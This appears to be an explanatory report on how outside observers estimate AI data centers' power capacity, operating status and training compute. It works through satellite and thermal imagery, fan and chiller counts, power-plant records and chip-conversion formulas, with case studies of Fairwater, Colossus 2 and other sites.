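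Spare towers may explain part of the gap. At another campus with seven towers and 79 MW per building, Epoch AI (2026) judged that two buildings were running close to full capacity when vapour was rising from five of the seven. But five towers would still have a nominal capacity of 150 MW. The standard rating may also be too high for a humid summer day, when water evaporates more slowly.

Google's designs are a better guide to IT power per fan than the cooling towers' rating is. Ontiveros and colleagues describe three Google data centers that share 28 tower cells, each with its own fan, for about 200 MW of IT power, or about 7 MW per fan. Omaha's 79 MW works out at 5.6 MW per fan, while the permit implies 15 MW per fan. The permit therefore confirms that Epoch AI can estimate a tower's rating from its fans, but it doesn't test the conversion from cooling capacity to IT power.

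### Fairwater: the wrong kind of fan

Microsoft's Fairwater data center in Mount Pleasant, Wisconsin, has large fans that look like those of cooling towers. Epoch AI applied its cooling tower model to them and got an estimate of 1.5 GW, which it considered unrealistic for a building of that size. It later learned that the fans belonged to air-cooled condensers, which don't evaporate water.

Microsoft had described the system publicly. Tom's Hardware's *Microsoft announces world's most powerful AI data center* reports that hot water circulates in a closed loop to cooling fins on each side of the building, where 172 fans cool it. Each fan is 20 feet (6.1 metres) across, larger than the tower fans at Omaha, so an observer judging by fan size alone would have mistaken the system for cooling towers. A visible plume of vapour or a permit for large amounts of water would be better evidence of a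 tower.

Epoch AI's *Microsoft Fairwater Wisconsin* (2026) now gives the first building 369 MW of IT power, or about 443 MW of facility power at a peak PUE of 1.2. The misreading was too high by a factor of 3.4 or 4.1, depending on whether the 1.5 GW represented facility or IT power. This error is much larger than the twofold range from product specifications, because that range assumes the observer has identified the equipment correctly.

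Epoch AI's *Microsoft's Fairwater data center will use more power than Los Angeles* (2025) already called its Fairwater estimates more speculative than its others. It projected 3.3 GW for four buildings, or about 825 MW each, nearly twice the current estimate for the first building. The current estimate draws on company disclosures, regulatory filings and the chips the site is likely to use, and Epoch AI no longer lists the cooling model among its methods for the site.

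Other sources leave the first facility's size uncertain. Lockwood identifies it from photographs as a 450 MW project, which is consistent with Epoch AI's figure for facility power. SynMax, which sells satellite and drone monitoring, lists two halls of 72 MW and 42 MW, or 114 MW in total, in *Thermal Confirms Load at Microsoft's Fairwater MKE04* (2026). Only the larger hall has a big fan array. The smaller hall's cooling units are mounted on its side, so little of its equipment can be measured from above. If SynMax's two halls are Epoch AI's first building, the two estimates differ by more than a factor of three.

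### Amazon: no fans to count

The model does not cover Amazon's standard buildings. Ontiveros and colleagues found no outdoor cooling units at an Amazon campus in Manassas, Virginia, where the largest building has 50 MW of IT power. They think Amazon cools its servers with outside air, as Microsoft and Meta do in some of their older designs. In Microsoft's version, fans pull in air through filters, and the system adds moisture to cool it if necessary. The air then passes through the servers, heats up and leaves through exhaust fans.

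An observer who can't count cooling units can still compare buildings. Amazon repeats its designs, so a reliable figure for one building helps estimate the others. Epoch AI estimated 228 MW for four buildings in Ridgeland, or 57 MW each, which is fairly close to the 50 MW in Manassas. But this approach assumes that Amazon fits similar equipment into similar buildings, and a building of the same design with more chips might look no different from outside.

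### Colossus 2: 119 chillers and a claimed gigawatt

Colossus 2 is a stronger test of the method, because observers published estimates before the company disclosed its own figures. xAI bought the main building, a warehouse, in March 2025. By 22 August, *xAI's Colossus 2* (Ontiveros, Patel and Zhou, 2025) had counted 119 air-cooled chillers there. It estimated that they provided roughly 200 MW of cooling capacity, or 1.7 MW each, enough for about 110,000 of Nvidia's GB200 chips. Epoch AI counted 121 chillers in September and also estimated 200 MW.

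SpaceX's *S-1/A*, an amended version of its 2026 share prospectus, lists the first cluster as having about 110,000 GB200 processors and 210 MW of "compute power". Epoch AI takes this to mean the power of the servers alone and adds 14% for other IT equipment, for a total of 239 MW. The estimate of 200 MW was therefore about 16% too low, a good result for a method based on counting cooling units in a photograph. xAI may also have added chillers before the cluster started in October.

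On 17 January 2026 Musk posted that Colossus 2, the "First Gigawatt training cluster in the world", was operational and would reach 1.5 GW in April. Two days later Epoch AI replied that the site didn't have enough cooling to run 550,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips (the generation that includes the GB200) at full power, even in winter. 3DTested's *Elon Musk's xAI Colossus 2 is nowhere near 1 gigawatt capacity* (2026) put the cooling capacity at 350 MW and reported that Epoch AI expected the site to reach 1 GW in May.

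Epoch AI was also too optimistic. In November 2025, it forecast that Colossus 2 would pass 1 GW of facility power in February 2026, weeks after Musk's post. It later changed the forecast to May, and now dates the milestone to June.

### What the gigawatt could have meant

Musk didn't say what the gigawatt measured. Several figures for the site, or for both Colossus sites together, could be behind it.

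| Possible meaning | Size | Date |
|---|---|---|
| IT power of the computers running at Colossus 2 | 239 MW | January 2026 |
| Turbines supplying Colossus 2 | 495–576 MW | February 2026 |
| Facility power of both Colossus sites | About 810 MW | January 2026 |
| Chips installed at both Colossus sites | About 1,000 MW | 31 March 2026 |
| All 550,000 chips advertised for Colossus 2 | About 1,090 MW | Planned |

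The claim most naturally means that Colossus 2 could run a gigawatt of computers in January, and in that sense it was false. For it to be true, the site's cooling capacity would have had to be 2.9 times Epoch AI's estimate, which is more than the twofold error that product specifications allow.

The power supply, which came entirely from the turbines in Southaven, was also too small. *SpaceX 10GW in 2027* (Ontiveros, Knuhtsen and Nanos, 2026) puts that plant at about 495 MW in February, while the state's inventory rates its turbines at 576 MW. These figures don't depend on the cooling model, so a mistake about the fans could not explain both shortfalls.

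SpaceX's later figures agree. Its prospectus describes two clusters that were online at Colossus 2, with a combined 430 MW of compute power, and an expansion of a further 400 MW or more that was not yet fully operational.

The claim doesn't hold for January even if Colossus 1 is included. Its 340 MW of IT power brings the total for the two sites to about 579 MW, or 810 MW of facility power at a peak PUE of 1.4. Musk's post also named only Colossus 2.

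The prospectus suggests that the gigawatt figure might come from adding up the rated power of the GPUs at both Colossus sites. It repeats that xAI was the first company to deploy a "gigawatt-scale AI training cluster", but gives approximately 1.0 GW for Colossus 1 and Colossus 2 combined. SpaceX calls this measure Nameplate Compute Draw, which is the number of installed GPUs multiplied by their rated power. It excludes cooling and doesn't represent actual consumption. The total reached 1.0 GW on 31 March, ten weeks after the post, with about 300 MW at Colossus 1 and roughly 700 MW at Colossus 2. Colossus 2 would therefore have been below 1 GW in January even by this measure.

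Musk may instead have been describing the finished project, although this doesn't fit his wording well, because he described the cluster as operational and treated 1.5 GW as the next upgrade. By the prospectus's figures, a GB300, the newer Blackwell chip, needs about 2 kW including its share of the server. If 110,000 of the 550,000 chips were GB200s and the rest GB300s, they would need about 1,090 MW.

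Epoch AI's estimate of 350 MW, with a likely error of a factor of 1.4, was enough to refute Musk's claim that Colossus 2 could run a gigawatt of computers, but it could not have refuted a claim of 450 MW. It also could not have shown how many chips xAI had bought or installed, because chips can sit in racks until the cooling is ready.

### How well the estimates agreed in June

By 15 June 2026, Epoch AI had three kinds of evidence about Colossus 2's capacity. The cooling equipment could support about 850 MW of IT power and the turbines about 900 MW. SpaceX's three phases added up to at least 830 MW of compute power.

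The first and last of these figures measure different things, though they look almost identical. Adding 14% to the 830 MW gives 946 MW of IT power, the figure Epoch AI published. On the same basis, the cooling estimate was 10% lower and the generation estimate 5% lower. The agreement is still close, but it is weaker evidence for the model than the chiller counts of 2025, because Epoch AI already had the prospectus when it made the comparison. The prospectus gave no date for completing the last phase, so Epoch AI needed the cooling and turbines to judge that the expansion had happened by June.

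A later disclosure makes the agreement less certain. *SpaceX's ambitious compute goals could require over two million Nvidia Rubin GPUs*, from The Decoder, reports that SpaceX's quarterly report gave its capacity as 1.4 GW. If this is the same measure as in the prospectus and covers only the two Colossus sites, about 1.1 GW was at Colossus 2. That would be about 1,250 MW of IT power, which matches Epoch AI's newer estimate of 1,246 MW. The June cooling estimate would then be about a third too low, outside the error range Epoch AI reports. But SpaceX's measure counts installed chips, and some may have been waiting for more cooling equipment.

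## Telling whether a site is running

A data center can look finished for months before its computers start. Four states are easy to confuse.

| State | What it means | What outsiders could use as evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Equipment installed | The cooling units, generators and perhaps the servers are in place | Ordinary satellite images for outdoor equipment, company statements for servers |
| Power connected | Electricity can reach the building | A finished substation joined to power lines, connected turbines, utility statements |
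| Servers switched on | The computers draw power and release heat | Moving fans, warm cooling units, vapour above cooling towers |
| Servers busy | The computers are working, not waiting for work | Power use over time, from a meter or an on-site plant's records |

Busy servers are hard to tell from idle ones because both release heat. *Assessing the Carbon Emissions and Energy Consumption of U.S. Hyperscale Data Centers* (Guidi, Dominici and colleagues, 2026) uses an estimate that an idle conventional server draws 34.2% of its full power. At that rate, a hall whose servers draw 100 MW at full power would still need about 20 chillers of the size used at Colossus 2 when all the servers are idle.

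### When "operational" means "finished"

When a building looks finished, Epoch AI often infers that it is running, as it did at Ridgeland. At another campus, it labelled a second building operational in November 2024 because the roof had been complete for eight months and the cooling towers looked newly finished. This is a reasonable guess, since owners lose money on chips that sit unused.

A data center can look complete but not be running because it lacks a power connection. At Microsoft's SAT14 data center in San Antonio, two data halls had chillers and looked complete, but the substation was unfinished, so Epoch AI delayed its estimated start date to July 2024, according to Epoch AI site notes republished in Globaia (2026).

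Snow provided more direct evidence at Alibaba's data center in Zhangbei, in northern China. In an image from 23 December 2025, some chillers on Buildings 4 and 5 had snow in their fan openings. Warm air from a running chiller would have melted it. The buildings could still have been running, because other chillers could have handled the winter load. Epoch AI counts these buildings as operational from 3 January, when it expected their new cooling to be finished.

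Some judgements rely on the owner's statements. TechSpot reports that Epoch AI's evidence for Colossus 2 included connected turbines and Musk's statement that 110,000 GPUs were operational.

### Coloured fringes on moving fans

A single ordinary satellite image can sometimes show that cooling fans are turning. Epoch AI's *Meta Eagle Mountain* describes coloured motion artefacts on many fans, and cars parked at the entrances, as strong evidence that two of Meta's buildings are operational. It puts the site's IT power at 133 MW.

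The colours appear because many satellites record the colour bands of an image at slightly different times. Moving objects don't line up when software combines the bands, which leaves coloured edges. *Exploiting Satellite Focal Plane Geometry for Automatic Extraction of Traffic Flow* (Krauß, 2014) gives a delay of about 0.3 seconds between two groups of bands on the WorldView-2 satellite. A car at 50 km/h moves about 4 metres in that time. A fan turning 500 times a minute makes two and a half turns, so its blades can appear in different positions in different colour bands.

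The blades stay within the fan's circle, so the pixels have to be small compared with the fan. *Vehicle Vectors and Traffic Patterns from Planet Imagery* (2024) calculates that images with 3-metre pixels and a delay of about 0.8 seconds show coloured fringes on vehicles travelling at 50 km/h or more. A one-metre chiller fan would fit inside one of those pixels, however fast it turned. Even WorldView-2 has colour pixels 2 metres wide, so the method should work better on large fans than on small ones.

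In the closest independent test, which was on traffic, Krauß's software found 51% of the 4,020 moving vehicles that people had marked in an image of Munich. Of the objects it detected, 43% matched no marked vehicle, though some of these were real vehicles that people had missed. It failed mostly where vehicles had little contrast with the road or were under haze. Checking a known row of fans is easier, but a lack of colour is still weak evidence that the fans are not turning.

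The number of fans running also depends on the weather. A site may need few on a cold morning and nearly all on a hot afternoon, so an image from a summer afternoon is the most useful. Fans can also run during a test before the servers start. Parked cars are some evidence of regular operation, but they could belong to contractors, and their number depends on the hour and the day of the week. Each image captures less than a second of activity, and sharp images may be months apart, so this method usually can't give an exact start date.

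### Heat seen from orbit

A thermal camera records infrared radiation from warm surfaces, so it also works at night. In December 2025, SatVu, a British company that sells thermal images, released one of a bitcoin mine in Rockdale, Texas, with a resolution of 3.5 metres (SatVu, 2025). According to SatVu, heat on the rooftop chillers, transformers and electrical yards shows which parts of the mine are active. At that resolution, the image can distinguish groups of equipment but not the individual fans on a chiller.

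SatVu also described the image as showing near-real-time activity inside the mine, but the camera recorded heat on the outside, and the image was probably about two years old. Space.com's *Satellites reveal heat leaking from largest US cryptocurrency mining center* says it most likely dates from 2023, because the company's only satellite, HotSat-1, failed that December. Payload's *SatVu Plans to Target Data Center Market with HotSat-2* confirms that SatVu had no satellite in orbit when it released the image.

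SatVu's *Thermal eyes on global data-centre expansion* (2026) tells investors that thermal images will often reveal that a data center has started running days or weeks before its owner announces it. Clouds block thermal infrared, although SatVu advertises monitoring "24/7, regardless of weather". SatVu still had no working satellite when it published this in January. Its replacement satellite, HotSat-2, launched on 30 March, according to the World Meteorological Organization's record *Satellite* (2026). SatVu would need a constellation of satellites to provide the 20 images a day it hopes to offer.

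HotSat-2 crosses the equator around noon and midnight local time. The midnight pass should be better for observing data centers because the midday sun also heats roofs and car parks. An image from HotSat-1 showed heat spreading from car parks in Las Vegas. On a hot day, an observer could mistake a roof heated by the sun for one heated by equipment inside, or miss a cooling unit that is only slightly warmer than its surroundings.

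SatVu's first HotSat-2 images, in *First light, real insight* (2026), show two refineries and a gas export plant, but no data centers. One image shows activity at a Cuban refinery two days before the government announced its first products from domestic crude. This offers some support for using such images as early warning, but a refinery is a different kind of heat source from a data center.

Independent research on data centers is at an early stage. HAQAST (2025), a NASA-funded air quality and health team, explored free thermal images from the Landsat 8 satellite, using QTS's Atlanta 1 data center as an example. Landsat's thermal pixels are about 100 metres wide, so a building the size of one at Abilene would cover only four or five of them. The satellite passes over a site every 16 days, and clouds can block its view. The team's example was one working building, so it doesn't show whether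 the method could be used to identify one that was switched off.

Even with sharper images, heat from the roof of a shared building wouldn't show which tenant's computers were on. xAI has a cluster of about 12,400 GPUs in a QTS building in Atlanta, but Epoch AI doesn't attribute the cooling there to xAI alone because the building has other tenants.

### Thermal drones at Vineland and Abilene

Drones fly close enough for analysts to compare individual cooling units. SynMax flew one over a data center in Vineland, New Jersey, on 9 March 2026. The cloud company Nebius is building the site, with six planned units of 50 MW each. An industry database listed the first unit as operating since October 2025 and the second since February 2026.

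The first unit's cooling equipment was in place but uniformly cold, according to SynMax's *From Land Clearing to Thermal Signatures* (2026). The second was still a steel frame with only some of its wall panels. Ordinary photographs disproved the claim about the second unit, but thermal images were needed for the first, which looked complete. Epoch AI, in data republished by Globaia, dates the site's first chips to 15 April, about five weeks after the flight, which is consistent with SynMax's finding.

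SynMax's conclusion about Vineland is convincing, even though its report is partly an advertisement for its flights. All of the cooling equipment was cold, and 50 MW of running computers would have warmed at least some of it. A few servers might still have been on without producing enough heat to notice.

SynMax's *Vulcan Weekly Research* reports that thermal images showed warm cooling units at the first two buildings of Stargate Abilene. The images are good evidence that equipment in those buildings was on, and other evidence makes it likely that this equipment was AI servers. But SynMax claims too much when it calls the warm units definitive evidence of AI workloads on Nvidia's GB200 chips. Idle servers also produce heat, which undermines SynMax's further claim that cold units mean computers are idle or offline. A thermal camera can't identify the chips, and SynMax itself expects the first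 heat from the next two buildings to come from tests.

The images also don't establish when those servers started. The industry database lists 31 July 2025, while Crusoe says the site became operational on 30 September. SynMax doesn't date its flight, and a single flight could only show that the servers were already running by then. Epoch AI used an image taken on 26 September to judge that both buildings were likely to be fully operational.

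Cold, dry nights are best for thermal drones because warm equipment stands out and the sun isn't heating the roof. Rain, strong winds and flight restrictions can prevent flights. SynMax schedules only one or two flights a week across all the sites its clients care about, so it can check a claim that a site has started running but can't track the site's load from day to day.

### Records from on-site power plants

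If a site gets all its electricity from its own plant, the plant's output roughly equals the site's electricity use. An hourly output of 300 MWh means the site used an average of 300 MW, apart from losses and any energy going into or out of batteries. Months of hourly records could show servers starting up and how heavily the site used them, regardless of clouds or darkness. The Southaven drone images showed only which turbines were running during a flight.

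In the United States, many fossil-fuel plants that sell electricity and have generators above 25 MW must monitor their emissions continuously. The EPA publishes their hourly emissions and output, but the plants report quarterly, so the data can confirm a start only afterwards. A plant that serves only a data center may not have to monitor this way. Guidi and colleagues warn that the EPA's annual plant database may also miss behind-the-meter plants, and that it lacks the plant-specific data they need for generators under 25 MW. The turbines at Colossus 1 are below that size, at about 16.5 MW each. The permanent turbines planned for Southaven are above it, at about 29 MW each, but size alone doesn't guarantee public hourly records.

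Plant records are much less useful for a site that also uses the grid. At Abilene, SynMax saw exhaust from only one of the ten gas generators while the cooling units of both buildings were warm. An observer who looked only at the gas plant could have concluded that most of the computers were off.

### Estimating a year's electricity without a meter

National studies usually lack meter readings for individual data centers, so they rely on assumptions about how heavily the sites run. Guidi and colleagues, a Harvard-led team, estimated the electricity use of 403 large US data centers between May 2024 and April 2025. They started with a commercial list of 675 sites and kept those whose buildings they could locate and measure from building maps and aerial or satellite images. The list gave the power capacity of 397 of the 403, and the team estimated the other six with a statistical model based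 on floor area, climate and grid region.

They then calculated each site's consumption:

annual electricity = facility power × 8,760 hours × load coefficient

The load coefficient is the average share of its capacity that a site uses over the year. Dominici (2026), in *The Hidden Energy and Carbon Footprint of the Data Centers Powering AI*, says that the team could not observe how hard each building was running, so it modelled a range by applying four values to the whole sample.

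| Load coefficient | Basis | Total for 403 sites |
|---|---|---|
| 0.48 | Conventional servers, on sites designed for the maker's maximum power rating | 67.7 TWh |
| 0.58, the central case | Conventional servers, on sites designed for measured maximum power | 81.8 TWh |
| 0.663 | An estimate for servers, applied to whole sites | 93.5 TWh |
| 0.70 | Sites with more AI training | 98.6 TWh |

The central case equals about 1.8% of US electricity consumption. The 0.663 factor assumes that servers run at full power 48.8% of the time and idle at 34.2% of full power the rest: 0.488 + 0.512 × 0.342 = 0.663. This factor probably overstates a whole site's average power as a share of its capacity, because owners also build capacity for the hottest days, contingencies and future growth.

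An earlier draft, *Assessing the Carbon Emissions of United States Hyperscale Data Centers*, used only the 0.663 coefficient and reported 93.66 TWh. The later central estimate is 13% lower for the same number of sites, almost entirely because it uses a coefficient of 0.58. The team checked 0.58 using typical cooling overheads in different climates and got 0.59. That check supports 0.58 only weakly, because it assumes a 30% allowance for spare capacity and other inputs the team tried gave values up to 0.71.

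AI data centers may use a larger share of their power capacity than the average site in the study. The modelling behind the study's scenarios suggests 62–75% for AI training, close to Epoch AI's range of 60–80%. A campus with 1,000 MW of facility power would draw an average of 480 to 700 MW under the study's four values, and 600 to 800 MW under Epoch AI's range.

The method can't detect an idle building. It would assign an empty 40 MW data center about 203 GWh a year in the central case, the same as a working one. Such errors may partly cancel in a national total, but not in an estimate for one site. The code is public, but a data agreement keeps the site-level records confidential, so outsiders can't compare the study's figure for a particular building with a thermal image or a utility bill.

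## From megawatts to accelerators and training compute

An observer who knows a running site's IT power can estimate how many chips it has, then their combined computing rate, and then the largest training run the site could support. The first two estimates are fairly reliable if the observer knows which chips the site has. The third is much less certain because it also depends on how the owner uses the chips.

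### From IT power to H100-equivalents

Epoch AI uses three formulas:

chips = IT power ÷ (chip power × server overhead × IT overhead)

peak rate = chips × peak FLOP/s per chip

H100e = peak rate ÷ (1.979 × 10^15)

Chip power is roughly the most electricity that one accelerator can draw for a sustained period. Server overhead adds the power used by the ordinary processors, memory and networking in the same server. IT overhead adds the power used by the rest of the computing equipment in the building. Epoch AI sets the IT overhead multiplier at 1.14 for every type of chip, based on expert advice and Nvidia's reference design for its GB200 racks. Its *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) gives a plausible range of 1.00 to 1.35.

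An Nvidia H100, for example, draws up to 700 W. Its server needs 1,275 W per chip, so the server overhead is a factor of 1.82. Adding 14% for other IT equipment gives 1,453 W per chip. A site with 100 MW of IT power could therefore run about 69,000 H100s.

The peak rate comes from the manufacturer's data sheet. Nvidia usually advertises a rate that assumes "sparsity", a shortcut that skips some of the arithmetic and doubles the rate. Most large training runs don't use sparsity, so Epoch AI halves the advertised figure. It also uses the rate for 8-bit numbers, because it believes most frontier training runs now use them. For an H100 this gives 1.979 × 10^15 operations a second, the divisor in the third formula. Some laws and proposals for reporting large clusters set their thresholds in the same unit, FLOP/s.

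H100e measures chips' theoretical performance. Two sites with the same H100e may perform differently if their chips have different amounts of memory or exchange data at different speeds. Epoch AI notes that the conversion is most accurate for training, because arithmetic speed usually limits training more than memory speed does. It is a worse guide to how many users a site can serve. Epoch AI's *Publications* page reports that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its 8-bit computing capacity grew only 2.6-fold.

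Nvidia's product names can cause a twofold error in accelerator counts. Strictly, a GB200 is a "superchip" containing two B200 GPUs, and a GB200 rack holds 36 superchips, or 72 GPUs. Companies that report a number of GB200s usually, but not always, mean individual GPUs.

### Working out which chips a site holds

The best evidence of which chips a data center uses is a statement from the company. Without one, Epoch AI looks at which chips the owner was acquiring about one quarter before the building opened, to allow time for installation. For a Google data center that opened in early 2026, it assumes a mix of two TPU generations, v6e and v7. For a Microsoft data center that was running by the second quarter of 2025, it assumes Nvidia's B200.

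These acquisition figures are also estimates. Nvidia has disclosed that its five largest cloud and internet customers account for a little over half of its data center revenue, but not how much each one buys, so Epoch AI has to estimate each company's share.

If the owner was buying several types of chip, the observer has to divide the site's power among them, giving a larger share to chips that use more power. Suppose a company bought equal numbers of a 1,500 W chip and a 1,000 W chip. Of every 100 MW it added, 60 MW would go to the first type and 40 MW to the second.

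The one-quarter lag matters most when a new generation of chips is arriving. Nvidia started selling its Blackwell generation around the end of 2024, so a longer lag means more of the computers installed in 2025 used older chips. Epoch AI considers lags of half a quarter to two quarters plausible. Varying the lag across that range changes the estimated computing per megawatt for OpenAI's whole fleet by about 16% in either direction. The error for a single building could be larger, because it may contain only one generation of chips rather than the fleet's mixture.

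Purchase data are of little help in working out what xAI's sites contain, because Epoch AI's figures for xAI's purchases come from observing those same sites. For both Colossus sites, Epoch AI instead relies on statements from Musk and SpaceX. Without those statements, an observer would have had to assume that xAI was installing the same chips Nvidia was selling to its other customers.

### Why Google and Amazon are harder

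Google and Amazon design their own accelerators and also buy Nvidia's, so knowing who owns a building isn't enough to identify its chips. At the end of 2025, Google owned an estimated 3.7 million H100-equivalents (H100e) of TPUs and 1.2 million H100e of Nvidia chips.

Capital spending alone isn't enough to work out how many accelerators Google and Amazon have. Google's capital spending was about $90 billion in 2025, and Epoch AI estimates that $12–13 billion of that went on TPUs themselves. The rest includes buildings, Nvidia chips and equipment for ordinary cloud services. A large minority of Amazon's capital spending goes to warehouses and other retail infrastructure.

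For Google, confusing TPUs with Nvidia chips may not matter much. Epoch AI estimates that Google's recent TPUs average 1,009 H100e per megawatt of IT power, only 7% more than the mix of Nvidia chips it attributes to OpenAI. Picking the wrong generation of TPU could matter more. Broadcom, which supplies the chips to Google, shipped about 65% more of them in the third quarter of 2026 than in the second, but their total computing capacity doubled, so the average TPU was about 21% more powerful than a quarter earlier.

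Amazon's power capacity is harder to convert into accelerator counts because the company hasn't published power specifications for its Trainium chips. Epoch AI estimates from its own data center research that a Trainium2 needs 871 W of IT power. For other non-Nvidia chips, it multiplies chip power by 1.74, a combined server and IT overhead taken from Nvidia's GB200 racks. Amazon's servers may have a different overhead. The Trainium estimates in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* are also the least certain of those for any major chip.

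Confusing Trainium2 with Nvidia's GB200 would put an estimate off by a factor of 1.6. Amazon's standard buildings also have no cooling units to count, so an observer may be uncertain about both the power and the type of chip.

### Checking the conversion against a cloud bill

OpenAI has disclosed its power capacity, 1.9 GW at the end of 2025, which allows a check on the method. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) converts this into about 1.74 million H100e, with a 90% confidence interval of 1.25 to 2.19 million. Even when the company discloses its power capacity, the top of the range is 1.75 times the bottom. Most of this spread comes from uncertainty about what the 1.9 GW measures, how accurate it is and which chips OpenAI was using.

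Epoch AI also estimated OpenAI's computing capacity from its reported spending on cloud computing, which was $16.3 billion in 2025. Dividing the spending rate at the end of the year by the rental price of an H100e gives 1.64 million H100e, 6% below the estimate from power. The two methods agree less well for the end of 2024, giving 506,000 H100e from spending and 384,000 from power.

The agreement for 2025 is good evidence that the conversion works for a large fleet. But this check can't be done for a company that owns its data centers, because it has no cloud bill to compare against.

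### The first phase of Colossus 2

The cluster that started at Colossus 2 in October 2025 is a useful test because SpaceX later disclosed both its chips, about 110,000 GB200s, and the power of its servers, 210 MW. A GB200 has a peak rate of about 5.0 × 10^15 FLOP/s, so Epoch AI's figures for the cluster work out as follows:

210 MW × 1.14 = 239 MW of IT power

110,000 × 5.0 × 10^15 = 5.5 × 10^20 FLOP/s

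5.5 × 10^20 ÷ 1.979 × 10^15 = 278,000 H100e

The power also shows whether SpaceX was using "GB200" to mean a GPU or a superchip. Dividing 210 MW by 110,000 gives 1,909 W per processor. A server needs about 1,833 W per GPU and twice that per superchip, so the 110,000 are GPUs.

Suppose SpaceX had never disclosed the chips and an observer had only the 239 MW. The table shows what the observer would have concluded from different assumptions about the hardware.

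| Assumed hardware | IT power per chip | Estimated chips | Estimated H100e | Error in H100e |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia GB200 (correct) | 2,090 W | 114,000 | 289,000 | +4% |
| Nvidia GB300 | 2,216 W | 108,000 | 273,000 | −2% |
| Google TPUs, recent average | Varies | Varies | 241,000 | −13% |
| Amazon Trainium2 | 871 W | 274,000 | 180,000 | −35% |
| Nvidia H100 | 1,453 W | 164,000 | 164,000 | −41% |
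| Huawei Ascend, as at Horinger | Varies | Varies | 114,000 | −59% |

Assuming the correct chip, the GB200, gives a 4% error because SpaceX's servers use slightly more power per chip than the standard figure. The error happens to be smaller if we assume the GB300, which has the same 8-bit peak rate but uses 6% more power, so confusing the two would barely matter.

The most natural serious mistake would have been to assume that the first phase of Colossus 2 used H100s, since Colossus 1 mostly did. An observer who assumed this would have overestimated the number of chips by 49% and underestimated the computing capacity by 41%. In February 2025, Colossus 1 had 200,000 chips of the H100's generation on 278 MW of IT power. The first phase of Colossus 2 provided 39% more computing capacity than that with 14% less power.

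Huawei's chips show how far the ratio of computing capacity to power can vary between countries. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates that a site in Inner Mongolia has 170 MW of IT power but only 81,000 H100e. The site has 18% of Colossus 2's current IT power but 7% of its computing capacity.

Ontiveros and colleagues estimated the number of chips correctly by counting chillers, but perhaps only because two small errors cancelled out. Their estimate of 200 MW for 110,000 chips allows 1,818 W per chip, which is about what the server needs and leaves nothing for the rest of the IT equipment. With Epoch AI's overhead factor of 1.14, 200 MW would have supported only about 96,000 chips. But their cooling estimate was too low, which offset this error.

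These conversion factors will soon need updating. The Decoder reports that Musk has said SpaceX's expansion through 2027 will use Nvidia's next platform, Vera Rubin. Applying the GB200's ratio to those buildings would repeat the mistake of applying the H100's ratio to newer chips.

### From computing capacity to training compute

Training compute, the total number of operations in a run, depends on four quantities:

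training compute = peak rate × utilisation × time × share of the site used

Utilisation is the fraction of the peak rate that a job achieves. Chips fall short of their peak because they wait for data from memory or from each other, and because parts of a large cluster break down. If the whole first phase of Colossus 2 worked on one model for 100 days (8.64 million seconds) at 35% utilisation, the result would be:

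5.5 × 10^20 × 0.35 × 8.64 × 10^6 × 1 = 1.7 × 10^27 FLOP

Each of these inputs could be quite different.

**Utilisation.** The Information reports that an internal xAI memo put the company's utilisation at around 11%, and that a researcher at a rival firm said most competitors had difficulty exceeding 40%. Wccftech's *xAI Is Reportedly Using Just 11% of Its 550,000 NVIDIA GPUs* gives a typical range of 35–45%, with Google at 46%. The 11% seems to cover xAI's whole fleet, including quiet periods when researchers are analysing results, so it is probably too low for a large run in progress. Chips also usually do 16-bit arithmetic at half the 8-bit rate, so a run that reached 40% of the 16-bit peak would reach only 20% of the 8-bit peak used here.

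OpenAI trained GPT-4 in 90 to 100 days. According to Epoch AI, training times for leading language models have grown about 1.4-fold a year since 2020. On that trend, a typical leading run in late 2025 would have lasted about five months, so 100 days may be too short an estimate. Epoch AI also estimates that runs longer than about 8.6 months don't make economic sense, because hardware and algorithms improve so quickly that a developer would do better to start later with better ones.

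A single model may use only part of a site's chips. According to *SpaceXAI Colossus 2 Is Training 7 AI Models at Once*, a blog post by the Tesla accessories seller Basenor, Musk posted in April 2026 that seven models were training at Colossus 2 at once. The models ranged from about 1 trillion to 10 trillion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts), so they probably didn't each get one-seventh of the chips. If chips were divided in proportion to parameters, the largest model would get nearly half of those used for language models.

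The next table changes one input at a time. Its last two rows apply to an observer who has to estimate power from cooling equipment, with the usual error of a factor of 1.4, and infer the chips from purchases.

| Input | Value used above | Plausible range | Training compute, 10^27 FLOP | High ÷ low |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the phase used | All | One-seventh to all | 0.24–1.7 | 7.0 |
| Utilisation | 35% | 11–46% | 0.52–2.2 | 4.2 |
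| Time | 100 days | 90–262 days | 1.5–4.4 | 2.9 |
| IT power | 239 MW | 171–335 MW | 1.2–2.3 | 2.0 |
| Chip type | GB200 | H100 to GB200 | 0.98–1.7 | 1.8 |

If every error pushed the estimate in the same direction, the highest estimate would be almost 300 times the lowest. That is very unlikely, because some errors would cancel out. For independent quantities that are multiplied together, a better way to combine the ranges is to take the logarithm of each ratio in the last column, add up the squares of the logarithms and take the square root of the sum. Converting back from logarithms gives a combined range of about 16-fold.

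The share of the site accounts for about half of the sum of squares, utilisation for about a quarter and time for about 15%. Power and chip type together account for the remaining 10%. These proportions are rough because the ranges don't all represent the same level of confidence. If the 11% utilisation figure is wrong for a large run and the true range is 35–46%, utilisation becomes a minor uncertainty and the share of the site accounts for about two-thirds of the sum.

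Better satellite images would therefore do little to narrow estimates of training compute. Knowing the exact power and chip type would only reduce the combined range from 16-fold to 14-fold. Most of the remaining uncertainty is about decisions made inside the company.

### A ceiling on a run

The figure of 1.7 × 10^27 FLOP is the most computing one run could do if it had the whole first phase for 100 days at 35% utilisation. A longer or more efficient run could exceed it. At 100% utilisation, which nobody achieves, the hard limit for 100 days of 8-bit arithmetic is 4.8 × 10^27 FLOP.

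A data center's total computing capacity would be a poor estimate of the compute used in an actual training run, because developers use much of their computing for other work. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI split its computing in 2025 about equally between research and development and running finished models for users. In 2024, most of OpenAI's research and development computing went to experiments rather than the final training runs of released models. If that pattern continued in 2025, final runs used less than a quarter of OpenAI's total.

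Developers experiment partly to avoid wasting a large training run. In Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, Anthropic researcher Sholto Douglas explains that developers want to be sure their algorithms are right before they commit to a long and expensive run. A site could therefore be busy for months without producing a very large model.

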